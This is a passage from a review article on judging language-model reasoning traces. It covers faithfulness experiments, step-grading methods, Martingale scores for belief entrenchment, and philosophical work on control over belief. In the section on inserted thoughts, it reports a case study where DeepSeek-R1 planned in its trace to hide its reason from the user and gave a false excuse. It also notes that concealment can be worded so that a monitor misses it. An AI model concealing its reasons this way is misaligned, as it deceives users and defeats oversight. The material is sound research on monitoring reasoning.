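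Someone who reads one trace would still usually miss the hint. For the other two hints, the small models' figures barely rose with more traces. Zaman and Srivastava argue that chance would have produced similar growth for every hint, but when mentions are very rare, chance also produces almost no growth. The language model that looked for mentions was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and got the same results, but that check didn't cover these figures.

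Their main distinction doesn't depend on any of this. Faithfulness, as usually defined, covers both whether the trace drives the answer and whether it discloses every important influence. A teacher marking the model's reasoning mainly needs to know whether the trace drives the answer. The trace with three groups contains a real mistake that led to a wrong answer, so marking it down is fair. Someone who wants to know whether an outsider swayed the model needs disclosure, so a trace that leaves out the professor is inadequate even if it drove the answer.

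### Thoughts that researchers insert

Hint tests check whether a known influence on the answer appears in the trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead insert the influence into the trace themselves. Other researchers use the same technique to improve answers by inserting helpful sentences.

The researchers gave three open-weight models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". Each request had an item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. The researchers then inserted a thought that told the model to leave the item out and gave either a hateful or a plausible reason. The hateful reason was that Einstein was a human, and "I HATE HUMAN". A plausible reason was, for example, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Each model answered each request 100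 times without an insertion and 100 times with each version, for a total of 45,000 outputs.

After each of the 30,000 outputs with an insertion, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. A language model made these judgments, which matched the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

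| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item listed, hateful thought | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item listed, plausible thought | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Reason disclosed, hateful thought | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Reason disclosed, plausible thought | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The answers clearly depended on the inserted text, but it is less clear that they depended on the reasons in it. Each insertion contained a decision, such as "I must avoid Einstein", and a reason for it. Qwen3-235B left the item out about equally often with either reason, while DeepSeek-R1 left it out more often with the hateful reason than with the plausible one. If the models had weighed the reasons, they should have found the plausible one more persuasive. The hateful version was also more emphatic, so the models may have followed the decision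 and paid little attention to the reason. Lists like these also have no single correct answer, so a model could leave the item out without making its answer wrong.

The disclosure figures concern a later explanation, not the trace. Anyone who could read the first trace would have seen the inserted reason. In one case study, DeepSeek-R1's second trace, written before it explained itself, also contained the hateful reason, along with a statement that the user must never know and a plan to give an excuse about when Einstein had done his main work. That excuse then appeared in the visible answer. In another run, the second trace described the omission as a deliberately provocative choice, which a monitor might not recognise as concealment.

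The set-up of these case studies may have encouraged this secrecy. The system prompt told the model that its thinking was private, and the inserted text described leaving the item out as the model's own decision. When the researchers put a similar hateful instruction in the user's message instead, the model left out Abraham Lincoln and later explained that the user had asked it to.

The disclosure rates may also be too low. The researchers describe asking the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but they report a follow-up for every output with an insertion. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of its outputs with the plausible thought, so in those cases it had no omission to explain. If the 35.3% disclosure rate covers all outputs with the plausible thought, the rate among lists that lacked the item could be as high as 63%. The same correction would raise the rate for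 the hateful version only from 5.1% to at most 7%.

### Answers that researchers can read early

Experiments with inserted thoughts show that a trace can change an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead examines unaltered traces to find when the final answer becomes predictable. It calls a trace performative if the model is already confident internally but keeps writing as though it were still working out the answer.

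They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and many of its questions need mainly recall. GPQA-Diamond is a harder subset of GPQA, and its questions usually take several steps. At each point in a trace, the researchers predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small program trained for the purpose, read the model's activations up to that point.
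- Software cut the trace off and made the model answer immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to have settled on, or none.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were already quite accurate at the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began much lower and improved gradually. The researchers summarised this by comparing how fast each kind of accuracy rose. A score near zero means that the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the model's internal state came to indicate it:

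| | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is strong for DeepSeek-R1. For gpt-oss-120b, the score on the harder test is still about half the score on the easier one, so difficulty didn't remove the gap. The gap also partly reflects the monitor's instructions to name no option rather than guess too early, since a model can lean towards an answer without stating it.

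In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted its final answer with more than 90% confidence from the beginning. In another example, a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. The difference between the versions came up at step 38 of the trace, and the probe's prediction changed around then.

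These results also bear on the claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that the word "aha" doesn't mark a change of mind. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and stayed there. Changes of course, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, appeared 0.020 times per step in those traces and 0.045 times per step in the others. These phrases therefore seem related to the model's uncertainty, though they also appeared when it was confident. The researchers who ran the probe found no consistent link between when a change of course appeared in the text and when the probe's prediction moved.

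If the model has settled on its answer, the rest of the trace should be unnecessary, and it mostly was. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. But the remaining text may still be genuine reasoning. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still check it, and the Python question shows that a check can occasionally change the result.

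In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out that a probe that seems to detect a model's decision may be detecting the next word, because the model's activations must carry information about the word it is about to write. They trained separate probes to predict the next option the model would name and its final answer. On a synthetic puzzle, just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option, the probes predicted that option 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

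This doesn't overturn the results on MMLU. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on it with thinking switched on and found that, for a probe given the whole trace so far, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next option the trace would name. They caution that a predictable answer doesn't prove the model has settled on it. The forced answers are better evidence because they show directly what the model itself would answer without the rest of its trace.

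Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a simple probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any of its trace. They also steered the activations towards the opposite decision, which changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The trace then often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. That looks like rationalisation, but the steering may have worked partly by changing the trace, which then influenced the decision. Separating these possibilities would take something like Zaman and Srivastava's exchange of questions and traces.

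### Harder questions, stronger dependence

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in thousands of traces, cut off the rest and let the model continue, as in the example with five groups of pens. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. The table gives the share of edits that led to a wrong answer:

| Model | School maths | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
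|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, was the hardest of the three for every model. The first column isn't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers changed numbers or operations in the school maths and inserted false statements elsewhere. They therefore tried each kind of edit on both easy and hard problems, and found that difficulty mattered far more than the kind of edit. With Gemma, changing numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic, while inserting false statements led to one only 6.5% of the time on school maths. People who rechecked a random sample of Gemma's outputs put the rates in the three columns at 0%, 15% and 24%, a smaller increase in the same direction.

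A model can follow a false step in its trace even when it doesn't need the trace to reach an answer. On MMLU, Gemma followed false steps 7.5% of the time in high school psychology and 53.7% of the time in global facts. Factual questions rarely need a chain of steps, so Gemma was probably deferring to a confident statement about something it wasn't sure of. Edits near the start of a trace had more effect (33.5%) than edits near the end (22.5%).

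The distilled model's low rates may not show that reasoning models resist bad steps, because the researchers edited the solution it wrote after closing its thinking, and it presumably still had an intact trace to draw on. An answer can also stay the same because the model corrected the edit rather than ignored it. The split between corrected and ignored edits depended heavily on the wording of the instructions given to the language model that classified them. With Gemma, the share of unchanged answers classified as ignoring the edit ranged from 4% to 89%.

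Difficulty is relative to the model, since a large model may immediately answer a question that a small model has to work through. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their traces in most of the tasks they studied, and Boppana and colleagues could predict the answers of larger DeepSeek models earlier than those of smaller ones. He and colleagues found large drops in accuracy on competition maths when they replaced reasoning models' traces with filler, which fits the same pattern.

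A capable model would therefore probably answer £8 to the pens question after almost any edit to its trace, so preferring trace A to trace B would be a judgment about the text alone. On a problem near the limit of the model's ability, a judgment about the trace is more likely to be a judgment about how the model reached its answer. The drawback for anyone monitoring the model, as Jia and Mu point out, is that the problems where the trace matters most are also those where a wrong step is most likely to affect the answer before anyone can intervene.

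## How traces score against logical and probabilistic standards

A trace may be a bad argument even when the answer depends on it, so Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to check validity as well as faithfulness. Checking validity requires standards for the text itself and graders that can apply them to thousands of steps. Researchers have mostly used logical standards, checking whether each step is correct and follows from the earlier ones. Some have also begun to examine whether a model's confidence changes as probability theory requires while it works.

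### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed this research and found that different groups used the same words for different things. They sorted the criteria into four:

| Criterion | What it asks about a step | A step about the pens that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Is it true according to the question and any documents that came with it? | "Two pens cost £3" |
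| Validity | Is it free of errors? | "Four groups at £2 make £9" |
| Coherence | Do the earlier steps supply what it needs? | "Now multiply by the 4", when nothing has explained the 4 |
| Utility | Does it help to reach the right answer? | "Most pens contain blue or black ink" |

Trace A passes on all four. Trace B ("12 minus 4 is 8, so £8") is harder to mark, partly because researchers define validity in two ways. In maths, a step is usually valid if it is correct, and the subtraction is correct. Elsewhere, a step is valid if it follows from earlier steps or at least doesn't contradict them, and "so £8" doesn't follow from the subtraction.

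B is clearly incoherent because it doesn't explain where the 4 comes from. But Lee and Hockenmaier count a step as valid if a reader could eventually deduce it, even if the trace omits the working. A grader could therefore supply the missing argument and call B valid but incoherent. The verdict depends on how much the grader fills in. Lee and Hockenmaier accept that coherence is subjective, and note that annotators have disagreed about whether an explanation needs a step as trivial as "A part of something is present in that something".

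Utility can also be measured in two ways. A grader can check whether the step belongs to a known solution, and B fails this check. A grader can also estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. B does well on this measure because a model that has written "12 minus 4 is 8" will probably answer £8.

Solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer despite an invalid step. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people marked the first mistake. On its olympiad-level problems, 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained an invalid step.

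A grader that applies one criterion well may apply another badly. When Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores, graders that did well on validity usually did well on coherence too, but performance on groundedness only weakly predicted performance on validity. Graders trained to predict right answers were worse at spotting invalid steps than graders trained on validity labels. Training on examples that were good in both respects produced a strong grader.

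### People, models and proof checkers

Human labels are the usual reference for testing other graders, but they take experts a long time to produce. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians then marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, which took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake or used a result without justifying it. They passed 58% of the steps but a much smaller share of whole solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got over half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right.

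A trained step grader, often called a process reward model, is a language model that gives each step a number. In the version that *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) takes as its starting point, software inserts a marker after every step, and the grader's score μ is its probability of answering "Yes" there. Steps that score above a cut-off count as correct. The paper's own method also learns a number κ, which is higher when the score is more reliable, and marks down uncertain steps:

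adjusted score = μ − 0.5 × √(μ(1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

A step with μ = 0.8 gets 0.70 if κ is 3 and 0.75 if κ is 15. With a cut-off of 0.72, it would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

The meaning of μ depends on the grader's training. Some graders learn from human labels of correctness, while others learn from how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. The second kind would tend to reward trace B.

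A developer can also instruct a general-purpose language model to grade a trace. The judge in *PRISM* (2026) gives each step +1 if it is right, 0 if it is right but trivial, and −1 if it is wrong or depends on a wrong step. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses three models to score steps from 0 to 1. On 500 steps, their agreement was 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study classes a trace as flawed if its average score is below 0.8. A ten-step proof with one step scored 0 and the rest scored 1 therefore passes with an average of 0.9, even though the wrong step may invalidate the proof.

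Formal proof checkers are the strictest way to grade reasoning steps, but they work only on formal languages. In *HERMES* (2025), a model translates each step into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The translation has to compile. A model then translates it back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original step. Another program tries to prove the translated step only if the two match. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to reward correct steps during training, but needs no translation because its model writes formal proofs from the start.

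Translation is the weak point for ordinary traces. A checker would confirm that 12 − 4 = 8, so B would pass unless the translation also required the trace to show that this number was the price. *VeryTrace* (2026) converts traces into a simpler formal language and combines formal checks with a model's judgments. In a small test, it caught about 90% of errors, and about 90% of the errors it reported were real. However, the language forces some kinds of reasoning into coarse steps that the method can't check in detail, and the number of checks grows with the length of the trace.

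### How far to trust the graders

Counting how often a grader is right can be misleading, because a grader that passes everything will look good when most steps are correct. Pandit and colleagues therefore use a measure called balanced F1. If p is the share of correct steps that the grader passes and c is the share of faulty steps that it catches, then

balanced F1 = 2pc ÷ (p + c)

A grader that passes every step catches no faults and scores 0. One that tosses a coin for each step scores 50%.

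GPT-5 scored 85.8% at grading the steps of the olympiad solutions and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1%, but GPT-4.1 scored only 24.7%. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the faulty ones. Pandit and colleagues found this pattern among weak graders generally. Good results on easier tests did not carry over. One trained step grader with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3% at finding the first mistake in a solution on ProcessBench, but 37.3% on the new problems.

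Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, repeated the test with newer models and then tried DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long traces introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025):

| Grader | Olympiad solutions | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9% | About the same as the jury |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 58.4% |
| One copy of gpt-oss-120b, at best | 69.3% | 55.7% |
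| Jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 82.3% | 61.5% |

The members of the jury mark the steps separately and then argue about their findings, while a moderator that can't see the problem or the trace decides who speaks next. The jury cost about a sixth as much as Opus. Most of the jury's advantage came from pooling the findings, because each member missed different mistakes. Combining everyone's lists did better than the full discussion in two of the six juries the researchers tried.

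The 58% to 62% scored on long traces isn't far above chance. The olympiad solutions are finished work that a model wrote up for a reader, whereas DeltaBench contains the rough traces at issue here. DeltaBench also covers programming, science and general reasoning, so the roughness of its traces may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model's high scores for grading solutions are poor evidence that it can grade traces.

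Wang and colleagues also ran a jury on 1,920 traces that Nemotron 3 Super wrote for 2026 AIME problems. Traces with right answers had 0.99 flagged defects on average, and traces with wrong answers had 4.86. The gap was proportionally larger for defects the jury called fatal, which averaged 0.17 in traces with right answers and 2.31 in those with wrong answers. The overall average for right answers makes most of those traces look slightly worse than they were, because the defects were concentrated in a minority of them. In about two-thirds, the jury found nothing worse than a neutral remark.

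Nobody checked these defects by hand, and the traces came from only 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each. But some indirect evidence suggests the defects were real. For each of the 877 traces that the jury had faulted, the researchers had Nemotron attempt the problem again. It got 71.2% right when given only the steps at fault, and 76.2% when also given how serious each fault was and what had gone wrong.

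*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that model graders become more lenient when their context includes earlier rounds of checking and repairing work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test is circular when a developer trains a model to score well with one judge and then evaluates it with a judge from the same family. The model may have learned which errors that family misses.

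### Guesses and false starts

Suppose a model writes, "Pens are £2 each, so twelve cost £24. Wait, £2 buys three. Four groups at £2 make £8." A mathematician using the *Hard2Verify* rules would mark the first sentence wrong, which is enough to fail the solution. That is fair for an exam answer, but a trace is closer to a student's rough work. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing measures don't suit traces with hesitation and backtracking, because they score a mistake low even if the model corrects it in the next line.

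Some false statements in a trace are not mistakes. For example, a proof that there is no largest whole number may start from the assumption that there is one and derive a contradiction. Counting that assumption as an error would be wrong, because the proof includes it only to show that it is false.

A better approach is to judge each statement by its role in the trace. A supposition need not be true, but what the trace derives from it should follow. A claim that the trace later relies on should be true. A claim that the trace withdraws is useful evidence that the model made a mistake, but it isn't part of the argument for the answer. These roles belong to the text, so this approach doesn't require the model to assert or suppose anything as a person would.

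Researchers already have some of the tools for judging traces. *ReasoningFlow* (2025) represents a trace as a network of passages in which backtracking and proof by contradiction form recognisable patterns. The later *ReasoningFlow* (2026) labels assumptions, plans and reflections separately from conclusions. DeltaBench's annotators recorded whether each section tried a new strategy, whether it was useful and whether it contained errors, so a section can be marked correct but useless. *AbductionBench* (2026) instructs its judge to count unresolved contradictions separately from mistakes that the model openly corrects. Ruling out a possibility doesn't count as a correction, because considering it wasn't a mistake.

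The grader has to follow a claim through the rest of the trace, because a model may write "wait, that's wrong" and still use the £24 three lines later. One of the most common problems the jury found in Nemotron was a long stretch of reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected. The jury called nearly all of these cases fatal.

### How confidence should change

Logical criteria are less useful for a question such as whether a candidate will win an election. A trace can contain no false steps and still give too much weight to whatever favours the model's first guess. To look for this, *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's confidence before and after it reasons.

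Their standard comes from Bayesian probability, in which a reasoner revises each belief in proportion to how well the evidence supports it. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and is waiting for a poll that is equally likely to be good or bad. If a good poll would raise the forecast to 80%, a bad one should lower it to 40%, so that the average stays at 60%. If the forecaster expected the poll to raise the forecast on average, the forecast should already have been higher. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and possible pieces of evidence e:

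Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

This is the martingale property. A reasoner can expect to change its mind, but it shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. If b is the first belief and Δ is the final belief minus the first, the average of Δ should be zero for every value of b:

E[Δ | b] = 0

To test this over many questions, He and colleagues fit a straight line:

Δ = β₀ + β₁b + error

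The slope β₁ is the Martingale score. In a large sample it equals the covariance of Δ and b divided by the variance of b, and the covariance is

Cov(Δ, b) = E[Δb] − E[Δ]E[b]

If the martingale property holds, E[Δ] is zero. E[Δb] is also zero, because it is the average of b × E[Δ | b], so the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means the reverse.

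Suppose a model answers four questions as follows:

| First belief | Final belief | Change | First belief minus the mean of 0.5 | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.3 | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.10 | +0.3 | 0.030 |

The changes average zero, so they need no adjustment. The products add up to 0.07, and the squares of the numbers in the fourth column add up to 0.20. The slope is 0.07 ÷ 0.20, or 0.35. When the model's initial belief is 0.1 higher on one question than on another, it tends to rise by 0.035 more.

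The score can't be used to judge a single trace, since the arguments may justify moving from 0.8 to 0.9. A slope of zero doesn't prove that a model reasons well, either. A model that raised every belief by 0.1 would have a slope of zero, though its changes would be perfectly predictable. Most people would call a model entrenched if it never changed its beliefs, but its slope would also be zero.

### Entrenchment in six models

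He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The questions included forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of itself. It did this without a system prompt, with a prompt that encouraged critical thinking, and with a prompt that told it to argue only for its existing belief.

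Of the 54 combinations with step-by-step reasoning, 51 had positive scores, and 48 of those were statistically significant. The average scores were 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These scores are per reasoning step, so the effect could add up over a whole trace. Encouraging critical thinking made little difference overall. Debate brought forecast scores close to zero but raised GPT-4o's score on papers with no system prompt from 0.073 to 0.189.

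All three negative scores came from decisions about papers under the prompt to argue only for the existing belief. This is puzzling because that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment.

DeepSeek R1 was the least entrenched of the six models and the only one that had learned to write long traces through reinforcement learning. He and colleagues say they have not studied such models systematically, so their results are mainly about ordinary models that reason when asked to.

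To see whether entrenchment matters, He and colleagues compared Martingale scores with accuracy, which they measured using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. For step-by-step forecasts, a Martingale score of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale score of 0.04 went with one that was worse. They describe a similar relationship in all their set-ups, but their limitations section says that they did not demonstrate it for decisions about papers. The evidence is also a correlation across set-ups, so although they allowed for differences between models and prompts, something else could still make a model both more entrenched and less accurate.

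### Other explanations for a slope

A positive slope can come from sound reasoning that starts with an estimate too close to 0.5. Suppose the final beliefs in the four-question example are well calibrated, so that when the model moves from 0.8 to 0.9, the event happens 90% of the time. The slope is still 0.35, but the reasoning has improved every belief. Comparing both the first and the final beliefs with outcomes would distinguish this from entrenchment, but only for questions with known outcomes, and He and colleagues recommend the score partly for questions without them.

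Random error in measuring the first belief has the opposite effect. If the measurement happens to be too high, the first belief looks higher and the change looks smaller. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that if true beliefs have variance V and the errors have variance σ², a perfectly rational reasoner will appear to have a slope of

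−σ² ÷ (V + σ²)

The first beliefs in the example have a variance of 0.05. Random errors of about 0.1 in either direction would add a variance of 0.01. This would give a rational reasoner a slope of −0.17 and reduce the example's slope from 0.35 to about 0.13. Because these errors lower the slope, they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may have made entrenchment look smaller than it was.

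Systematic errors are a more serious problem, because the beliefs come from a judge. GPT-4o read each model's steps and gave a probability before the first step and after each one. It was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the first probability may be GPT-4o's opinion of the question, and the later ones may show how far the other model's arguments persuaded it. If both models initially favor the same answer, which is likely when they have learned from similar text, the judge's confidence could rise with each argument and produce a positive slope. The judge also received all the steps at once, so later steps could have influenced its earlier probabilities.

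The researchers checked the judge against other raters. Its figures correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about 20 problems. These correlations show that different observers respond to the text in similar ways, but not that the figures match the confidence the model would have reported if asked. The researchers used a judge because models often report their own confidence badly.

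### When new data arrive

In He and colleagues' main experiments, the model received no new information while it was reasoning. Akke and colleagues applied the test to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on searches for the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a batch of experiments and then received the results. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to estimate, from the reasoning trace, the probability the model assigned to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best combination.

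To remove the effect of random error, Akke and colleagues brought in the belief from one round earlier:

corrected slope = Cov(next change, previous belief) ÷ Cov(current belief, previous belief)

A random error in the previous belief doesn't appear in the current belief or in the next change, so it no longer distorts the result. In a test on a simulated, perfectly rational agent whose beliefs were measured with error, the ordinary method gave a slope of −0.035 and the corrected one gave +0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction needs at least three measurements, so it wouldn't work on the example's four pairs of beliefs, which contain only two measurements each. It also assumes that errors in different rounds are unrelated, which wouldn't hold for a judge with a lasting bias.

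Even after the correction, the slopes were negative in every round. The models overreacted to new results, and their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. This happened whether the prompt named the real chemicals or disguised the task as a choice between cars, animals and trees. Akke and colleagues got the same result when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose instead of relying on the judge, so a quirk of the judge is unlikely to explain it.

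Models can cling to their views when they think alone, and sometimes they also do so when they get new evidence, instead of overreacting to it. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models new information that counts against a conclusion, and finds significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly said that the information weakened the conclusion but still accepted it. Qwen3-32B showed less bias with its thinking mode on. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports more favourable results. When large models weighed evidence in imaginary trials, stronger evidence moved them further, and the order of the evidence made only some difference.

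These studies differ in their models, tasks and ways of measuring belief, so they don't establish a general tendency in either direction. A Martingale score from election forecasts is a poor guide to how the same model will handle laboratory results.

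## What partial control implies for judging a trace

A low score for validity or calibration sounds like a criticism of the model. But models follow only some instructions about their traces, and it seems unfair to criticise anything for what it can't control. Philosophers have debated a similar problem in people, who face criticism for their beliefs even though they can't simply choose different ones.

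### Whether anyone has a duty to believe

A shopper may badly want twelve pens to cost £6, but can't come to believe it just by deciding to. In 1988 the philosopher William Alston used this limit to attack the idea that a justified belief is one we have permission to hold, much as we have permission to park in some places and not in others. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

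- A duty, permission or prohibition can apply only to something over which a person has voluntary control.
- People don't have enough voluntary control over their beliefs.
- So duties, permissions and prohibitions don't suit beliefs in general.

To show that people lack this control, Alston went through several kinds of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) gives everyday examples. Most people can picture a pine tree instantly. Turning on a light is also quick, but it depends on working wiring. Getting fit for a marathon takes months. People also influence things without aiming at a particular result, as when someone's politics gradually change because they spend time with relatives who hold different views.

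Alston denied that people can directly choose whether to believe something that seems obviously true or false, and thought there were too few doubtful cases to support a general theory. People can look for more evidence, but they rarely do so to reach a particular conclusion, and it rarely changes ordinary beliefs about what they see or remember. Longer efforts, such as avoiding everyone who disagrees, seldom produce the intended belief. Alston accepted that people influence their beliefs, but didn't think this amounted to control.

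Mattey's *Epistemic Obligation* mentions a simple solution, which is to limit duties to cases where people are free to decide. If those cases are as rare as Alston claims, most beliefs would then carry no duties.

The Harvard handout suggests that the argument proves too much. Whatever makes it plausible that duties require voluntary control also makes it plausible that reasons do. But then nobody would have reasons for their beliefs, and dark clouds would not be a reason to expect rain. So something must be wrong with the principle, or at least with reading "can" as "can at will".

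Another response is to attach the duties to something people do control. Altschul accepts both of Alston's premises and argues that we are responsible for the activities that influence our beliefs, but not for the beliefs themselves. Reflection is one such activity. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone knows that the sea may rise by 0.6 metres by 2100 and learned years ago that much of Tuvalu lies lower than that, but has never connected the two facts. They could connect them by stopping to think, even if they cannot choose what to believe.

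*Deontology and Descartes' Demon* (2008) compares Alston's position to responsibility for digestion. In its example, Emma has a duty to look after her health, so she is responsible for what type of digester she is. If her stomach just happens to misdigest a pie, she isn't responsible for that.

### Standards that come with a role

Richard Feldman replies that some standards apply to people because of their role, whether or not they can meet them. A teacher ought to explain fractions clearly, and one who can't still falls short as a teacher. Feldman thinks believers likewise ought to believe what their evidence supports, because that is part of doing a believer's job well. A person may fail at this without deserving blame.

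An obvious objection is that people don't choose the role of believer and can't give it up. Feldman's "ought" may also be closer to the sense in which a clock ought to keep time than to a duty. If so, it doesn't help defend duties to believe, but it is enough for judging whether a belief is good or bad as a belief.

### Weighing reasons as a form of control

In *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), Hieronymi agrees with Alston that nobody can believe at will, but denies that this leaves people without control over their beliefs. Hieronymi starts by defining a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. We can ask of any belief whether it is true and whether it would be useful to hold. Suppose a detective is wondering whether the butler committed a murder. The butler's wish for revenge bears on whether he did it. If someone threatens to kill the detective unless the detective believes the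 butler is guilty, the threat bears on whether the belief would be useful, but not on whether the butler did it.

These two kinds of reason go with two kinds of control. People exercise evaluative control over a belief when they answer the question it is about. A driver who thinks the airport is 45 minutes away reconsiders after learning that the trip will be in rush hour, and expects a longer drive. The driver doesn't need to do anything else to form the new belief, because settling the question already means believing the answer.

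Managerial control is the kind of control we have over objects like coffee cups, and people can sometimes use it on themselves. Someone kept awake by worry about friends driving home through a storm has a good reason to want to believe the friends are safe, so it is sensible to phone them. Wanting to sleep is a reason to call, but only the friends' answer is a reason to believe they got home.

Hieronymi argues that better psychological abilities wouldn't remove this division. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined people who could instantly will themselves into a useful belief and would then forget having done so. Hieronymi replies that they would still be acting on themselves to produce a belief, only very quickly. Once they had the belief, others could ask what showed it to be true. Its usefulness would not answer that question, because being answerable to it is part of believing something.

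Hieronymi can deny that a thermometer has control over its reading, even though the reading changes in response to the facts, because nobody can ask a thermometer to justify it. *In defense of doxastic blame* (2018) is more demanding. It agrees that people can deserve blame for beliefs they couldn't directly choose, but holds that neither being sensitive to reasons nor appreciating them is enough for this. Its account of control relies on people's influence over their beliefs.

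In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) holds people responsible for their inferences, but not for mere associations or for transitions wired into their visual system. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal. Nobody is to blame for seeing them that way, but anyone who knows about the illusion is responsible for not believing that the lengths differ.

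### From beliefs to traces

Alston, Feldman and Hieronymi wrote about people, so applying their arguments to traces extends them to a case they didn't discuss. Hieronymi's distinction is the most useful here because it separates two abilities that are both called "controllability".

Suppose a user asks the price of twelve pens and adds "reason in capital letters". This gives the model a reason to write in capitals but doesn't affect what the pens cost. If the user adds "the offer is limited to six pens, and after that they are £1 each", the answer should change from £8 to £10. Obeying the instruction about capitals is something like managerial control, and changing the answer is something like evaluative control, though neither comparison requires the model to have beliefs.

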